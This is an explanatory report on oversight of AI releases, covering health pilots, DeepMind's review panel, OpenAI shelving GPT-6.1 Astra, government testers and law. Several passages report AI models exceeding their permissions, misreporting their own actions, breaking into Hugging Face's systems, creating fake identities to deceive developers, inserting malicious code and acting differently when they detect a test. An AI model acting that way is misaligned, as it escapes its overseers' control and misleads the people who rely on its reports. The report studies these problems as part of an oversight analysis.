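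About three months in, Utah's Office of AI Policy reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence that patients had benefited, because it planned to measure most benefits later (*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system had found possible vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely.

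Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned about the pilot only after it had gone live. This repeated a mistake made with Foresight, which GPs' representatives also learned about late. In April 2026 the board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. State officials replied that they had thoroughly vetted the company's safety plan. They have since set up a joint working group with the board, which they could have done before the launch.

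Both pilots are manageable because the AI can make only a few kinds of decisions, and a physician can judge each one. A lab could run something similar for one feature of a chatbot, such as advice based on connected records. It would need to limit how many people could join, because the number of patients in a pilot is tiny at a frontier lab's scale. ChatGPT handles billions of health messages a week, which is more than 500 every second.

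### What automated tests can and can't do

Automated tests are the cheapest way to keep up with frequent releases. A lab can run thousands of scenarios on a new model overnight and use another AI model to mark the answers. It can then compare the results with the previous version's before any patient uses the new model.

The marking doesn't have to be perfect. If a lab runs 300,000 scenarios and the marker wrongly flags 1% of good answers, doctors would have to read about 3,000 of them, which is a lot of work but possible. Missed failures are more worrying. If the marker misses one dangerous answer in ten at random, the bound rises by only about 11%. But if the marker makes the same mistakes about asthma as the model, it could miss every dangerous answer on the subject, and a larger test would make the false result look more certain.

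The scenarios have a similar weakness. An AI model can easily turn 60 vignettes into 60,000 by changing names, ages and wording, but the larger set may still test only the same 60 questions. New illnesses, new combinations of symptoms and questions from real users would broaden the test much more.

Real conversations would be the best source of test cases, because real people give vague descriptions and leave out details, which invented patients tend not to do. They are also health data. The Royal Free argued that it had to test Streams on real records to make the app safe, and a lab could make the same argument about its users' chats. It would then need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and a legal basis before collecting any chats, and should ask users whether they want to take part.

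## Who can stop a release?

A lab can run 300,000 test scenarios and still release a model that fails them, unless somebody can block the release. That could be the company's own staff, outsiders it has invited in, a regulator or a court. DeepMind's invited reviewers had access to almost everything, but they had no power to block anything. OpenAI stopped one of its own models weeks before launch, but it seems nobody outside the company could have forced it to.

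### DeepMind's Independent Reviewers

When DeepMind launched its health division in February 2016, it announced a panel of nine unpaid Independent Reviewers to scrutinise the division. Research Professional News describes the panel as a response to concerns about the Royal Free project, but the announcement came two months before *New Scientist* revealed how many records DeepMind held.

Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind's co-founder, chose the members himself. None had worked with him before. They elected Julian Huppert, a former MP, as their chair.

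The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) set out its powers in its first annual report. Members signed no secrecy agreement and could speak to the press at any time. They set their own agenda and could hire any expert without asking DeepMind. Their budget was £50,000 a year, and DeepMind covered the difference when they spent £59,315 in the first year. Their only obligation was to publish an annual report. Hetan Shah, who ran the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies with sensitive data should copy the arrangement.

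The panel spent the money on investigations. A security firm examined the Streams app and the data centre and found 11 weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity. Usability specialists found that clinicians couldn't work the app's screen in surgical gloves. The specialists also wanted a better way to handle large numbers of alerts, because staff might begin to ignore them.

The panel had much less to say about the transfer of 1.6 million records, which it called its most important question. It commissioned a legal opinion from the law firm Mills & Reeve, which concluded that DeepMind was only a data processor and found no evidence that it had breached confidence or its contracts. The panel decided that any remaining problems with the tests were legally a matter for the Royal Free, which it had no role in reviewing. Its only criticism on this question was that the first contract was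 unclear. The ICO had ruled against the Royal Free the day before the panel published its report.

The reviewers had excellent access to DeepMind, including its unredacted contracts, but they did not discuss the transfer with the hospital that had sent the records.

### The second report and the end of the panel

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked harder questions in its second report: how DeepMind Health planned to make money, and whether hospitals might become locked into its products. It also asked whether Alphabet, which owns both DeepMind and Google, could order the health team to break its promises.

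For example, DeepMind promised on its website that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services". A breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud, which some people might see as breaking that promise. The panel accepted that the cloud was secure and saw no plan to use the data for advertising, but asked DeepMind to explain in simple language what the promise meant. It also recommended finding ways to make such commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by the owners.

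DeepMind took much of this scrutiny seriously. It dealt with the security weaknesses, published new contracts and set up an advisory group of more than 50 patients and carers. It also agreed to let the panel judge it against 12 principles, including transparency and reasonable profit. DeepMind's clinical lead wrote in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018) that the reviewers' challenges "make us better".

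The panel's terms were also changing. Reviewers would receive £6,157 a year, having asked to be paid because unpaid work limited who could afford to serve. They would give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. DeepMind's head of applied AI would have the final say on new members. The pay and the notice period were reasonable, but control over appointments would allow DeepMind to gradually choose more lenient reviewers.

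On 13 November 2018, five months after the panel's second report, DeepMind announced that its health team was moving to Google. It also planned to close the panel. A spokesperson said the panel had been a structure for a British operation and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for a global one, according to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*. That could be a reason to add members from other countries, but it doesn't explain why the panel had to close.

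Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* relayed a report that panel members had questioned their access to information, the power of their recommendations and DeepMind's independence from Google. The panel, itself one of DeepMind's voluntary commitments, had warned in its second report that the company's owners could undo those commitments.

### What a research ethics committee can do

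DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017) described the panel as free to ask any questions, explore any areas and reach its own conclusions, but the panel couldn't order DeepMind to stop.

An NHS research ethics committee usually knows less about a company than this panel did. It works mainly from an application, a study protocol and the leaflets patients will receive. But if the committee refuses, the research can't begin in the NHS. The researchers can appeal or reapply, but they did not appoint the committee and can't close it.

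The committee also gives its opinion before the work starts. DeepMind's panel first met after the Royal Free had finished all three of its live tests of Streams. Even with a veto, the panel could not have stopped the tests that the ICO later ruled on, although it could have delayed the app's launch in January 2017.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, and people expected it to appear in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

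Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety head, explained that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that one test covered whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other how it reported its own actions. The combination is worrying in an agent because a hospital's agent with both faults could open records unrelated to its task and then leave this out of its account of the work.

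OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is good evidence of deployment discipline, because stopping was expensive. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer event, and that some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson considers the cynical explanation that OpenAI wanted its technology to sound powerful, but points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

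OpenAI had also slowed down earlier that year. In its account of Astra's development, OpenAI says it paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. It held back some larger training runs for longer while it set stricter requirements, and restarted one on 28 August. It also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff use it. That is early enough to prevent something like the Medicare breach, if the evaluation tests for the right behaviour.

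OpenAI ran the tests on GPT-6.1 Astra, set the pass mark and decided to shelve the model, so outsiders mostly have to trust OpenAI that its review process works. Matching the previous model may also be a low standard. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, including creating fake identities to deceive software developers.

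That result is hard to interpret because the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's work on such tests, still found it concerning, partly because the model also attacked targets it had described as real. A successor could behave slightly better and still be unsafe to connect to a hospital's systems.

OpenAI said it would keep building on the same underlying model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A working check should often produce a delay of a month or so, provided the company fixed the fault instead of training the model to pass the test.

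### The resignation of David Robinson

Five days after OpenAI shelved the model, David Robinson announced in *The Atlantic* that he had resigned from the company after three and a half years. He had led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI moved from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the company's culture was broken.

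Robinson's main objection was to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's name for releasing systems, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He called this trial and error. He argued that it "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable, according to TechCrunch's report of the essay, relayed by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

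OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices and slows down when necessary. The decision on GPT-6.1 supports the claim about slowing down, but it doesn't resolve Robinson's complaint about the pace of the work, since a company can reject one model at the last check and still rush the others.

Robinson was well placed to see how much time the safety team had before each launch, but one former employee's essay can't establish how the whole company works. His resignation is better evidence of what insiders can do when they disagree with their managers, since he could leave and tell the public but couldn't make OpenAI slow down.

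He wanted frontier labs to be as rigorous as nuclear plants. A nuclear operator needs a licence from an outside regulator before it starts a reactor, however careful its own engineers are. Jackson makes a similar point about OpenAI. He thinks the company made the right decision about GPT-6.1 but says that relying on any private company to make such decisions is "negligent and naive", especially when its competitors may be less cautious.

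### What government testers can do

Government institutes in Britain and the United States test frontier models, but neither has a general power to block a release. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The UK's AI Security Institute has also tested models before release. Both institutes have depended on the labs' cooperation for this access.

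Outside testers can still find serious problems. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reported that the UK institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests. Most of the activity came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two actions involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models tried to create fake online identities and put malicious code into an open-source project.

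The project was real, although the institute says no harm resulted. Government testers therefore need the same checks on internet access as the labs do.

Later that month, OpenAI paused some of its work after finding that Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been right. The institute had tested Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off, so the result did not show how the public product would behave. But if Anthropic had been wrong, the institute could only have published its findings and tried to persuade the company.

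### What the law requires in California and the EU

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require a lab to get permission before releasing a model. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it.

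The law gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified, based on what OpenAI has said so far.

SB 53 also protects some employees who work on safety when they report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. This could help someone in Robinson's position who wanted to raise a problem before resigning. The law does not give the employee the power to stop a release, and its protection does not cover writing a magazine essay.

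The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its agents' past activity, so that penalty would cover less than two days of the search.

The EU's AI Act has much larger penalties. The developer of a general-purpose model can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to impose these fines in August 2026.

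Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer if it refuses. But these powers apply mainly once a model is on the market, and a lab does not need the Commission's approval to launch one.

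Privacy regulators have similar powers and have already used them against a frontier lab. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks, until it had given people more information and more control over their data. In Britain, the ICO asked the Royal Free for an undertaking and did not fine it. The law has since changed, and the ICO can now fine organisations up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

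Medical device regulators come closest to having a veto before release. If a product needs FDA clearance, the maker can't lawfully sell it until the agency clears it. But that requirement doesn't apply to a health chatbot that falls outside the device rules, as OpenAI's consumer product may.

### Why the Royal Free patients' claim failed

Andrew Prismall sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all the Royal Free's patients, using a court rule that lets one person represent everyone with "the same interest" in a claim. The others do not have to join the claim or even know about it.

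His first claim relied on data protection law. He dropped it after the Supreme Court ruled in *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a case about tracking iPhone users, that people had to prove damage or distress, not just a breach of the law, to get compensation under the 1998 Act. He then sued for misuse of private information, for which a court can award damages because someone has lost control of the information.

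A court can't hold 1.6 million individual hearings in a representative claim, so the claimant's lawyers had to rely only on what was true of every patient. They left out diagnoses, distress and anything else that differed between patients.

Suppose one patient's records included an HIV diagnosis, while another's showed only a visit for a sprained wrist, which she had already mentioned online. The first patient might have a strong claim and the second none. The representative claim had to work for both, so it was only as strong as the second patient's. Relying on the diagnosis in the claim would have helped the first patient, but then the two would no longer have had the same interest.

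The High Court threw out the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. Medical information is usually private, but the judges were not persuaded that every person in the group had a realistic claim, because some records might contain too little private information, or information the patient had already made public. The court thought such representative claims would always be very difficult to bring, because privacy depends so much on individual circumstances.

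The ruling did not make the transfer lawful, and individual patients can still sue, but few would pay a lawyer to recover what might be a small sum. The companies owed the patients nothing, whereas 1.6 million claims at £100 each would have come to £160 million, enough to make a company think carefully before accepting the records.

If some of the people whose data a company collected have no claim, one representative can't sue for them all. This weakens the financial reason to check a system before release. It is also somewhat perverse, because the more people a company collects data about, the more likely it is that some of them have no claim. A narrower group, such as patients with one sensitive diagnosis, might have a better chance, but its lawyers would have to show that the members' circumstances were similar enough.

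Matt Dinerstein's case against Google and the University of Chicago also failed before trial, though for a different reason. In both countries, patients found it hard to turn a complaint about how a company got their records into a claim for compensation. Regulators don't have that problem, so in Britain the threat of a large penalty now comes mainly from the ICO.

### Comparing the four

| Who | Independence | Information | Timing | Power to stop |
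|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Low, because the company employs them | The most | Before release, and at OpenAI before internal use | Yes, if the company's leaders agree |
| Invited outsiders, such as DeepMind's panel | Moderate, because they could speak freely but DeepMind chose and paid for them | A lot, but only about DeepMind | After the first transfer and tests | None |
| Government testers and regulators | High | Varies, and testers rely on the labs' cooperation | Some tests before release, most penalties after it | None for testers; regulators can restrict some products |
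| Courts | Very high | Little until the two sides exchange evidence | Nine years after the transfer in Prismall's case | Yes, but somebody with a valid claim has to ask |

A court could in theory act much faster than it did for Prismall by ordering a company to stop while the case continues. But people can only object to a project they know about, and the public did not learn the scale of the Royal Free transfer until two of the three live tests were over.

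Of the people in the table, only insiders routinely have both the information and the opportunity to stop a release in time, but they are also the easiest for a company to overrule. Giving invited outsiders a veto would help only if the company could not remove them for using it.

Under California's SB 53, a lab could give outside testers some power to stop a release without a new law. It could write into its published framework that it will not release a model until an outside tester has confirmed that the model passed certain tests. If it released the model without that confirmation, California could fine it for breaking its own framework. The lab could still rewrite the framework, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. DeepMind's reviewers had no such protection when the company closed their panel.
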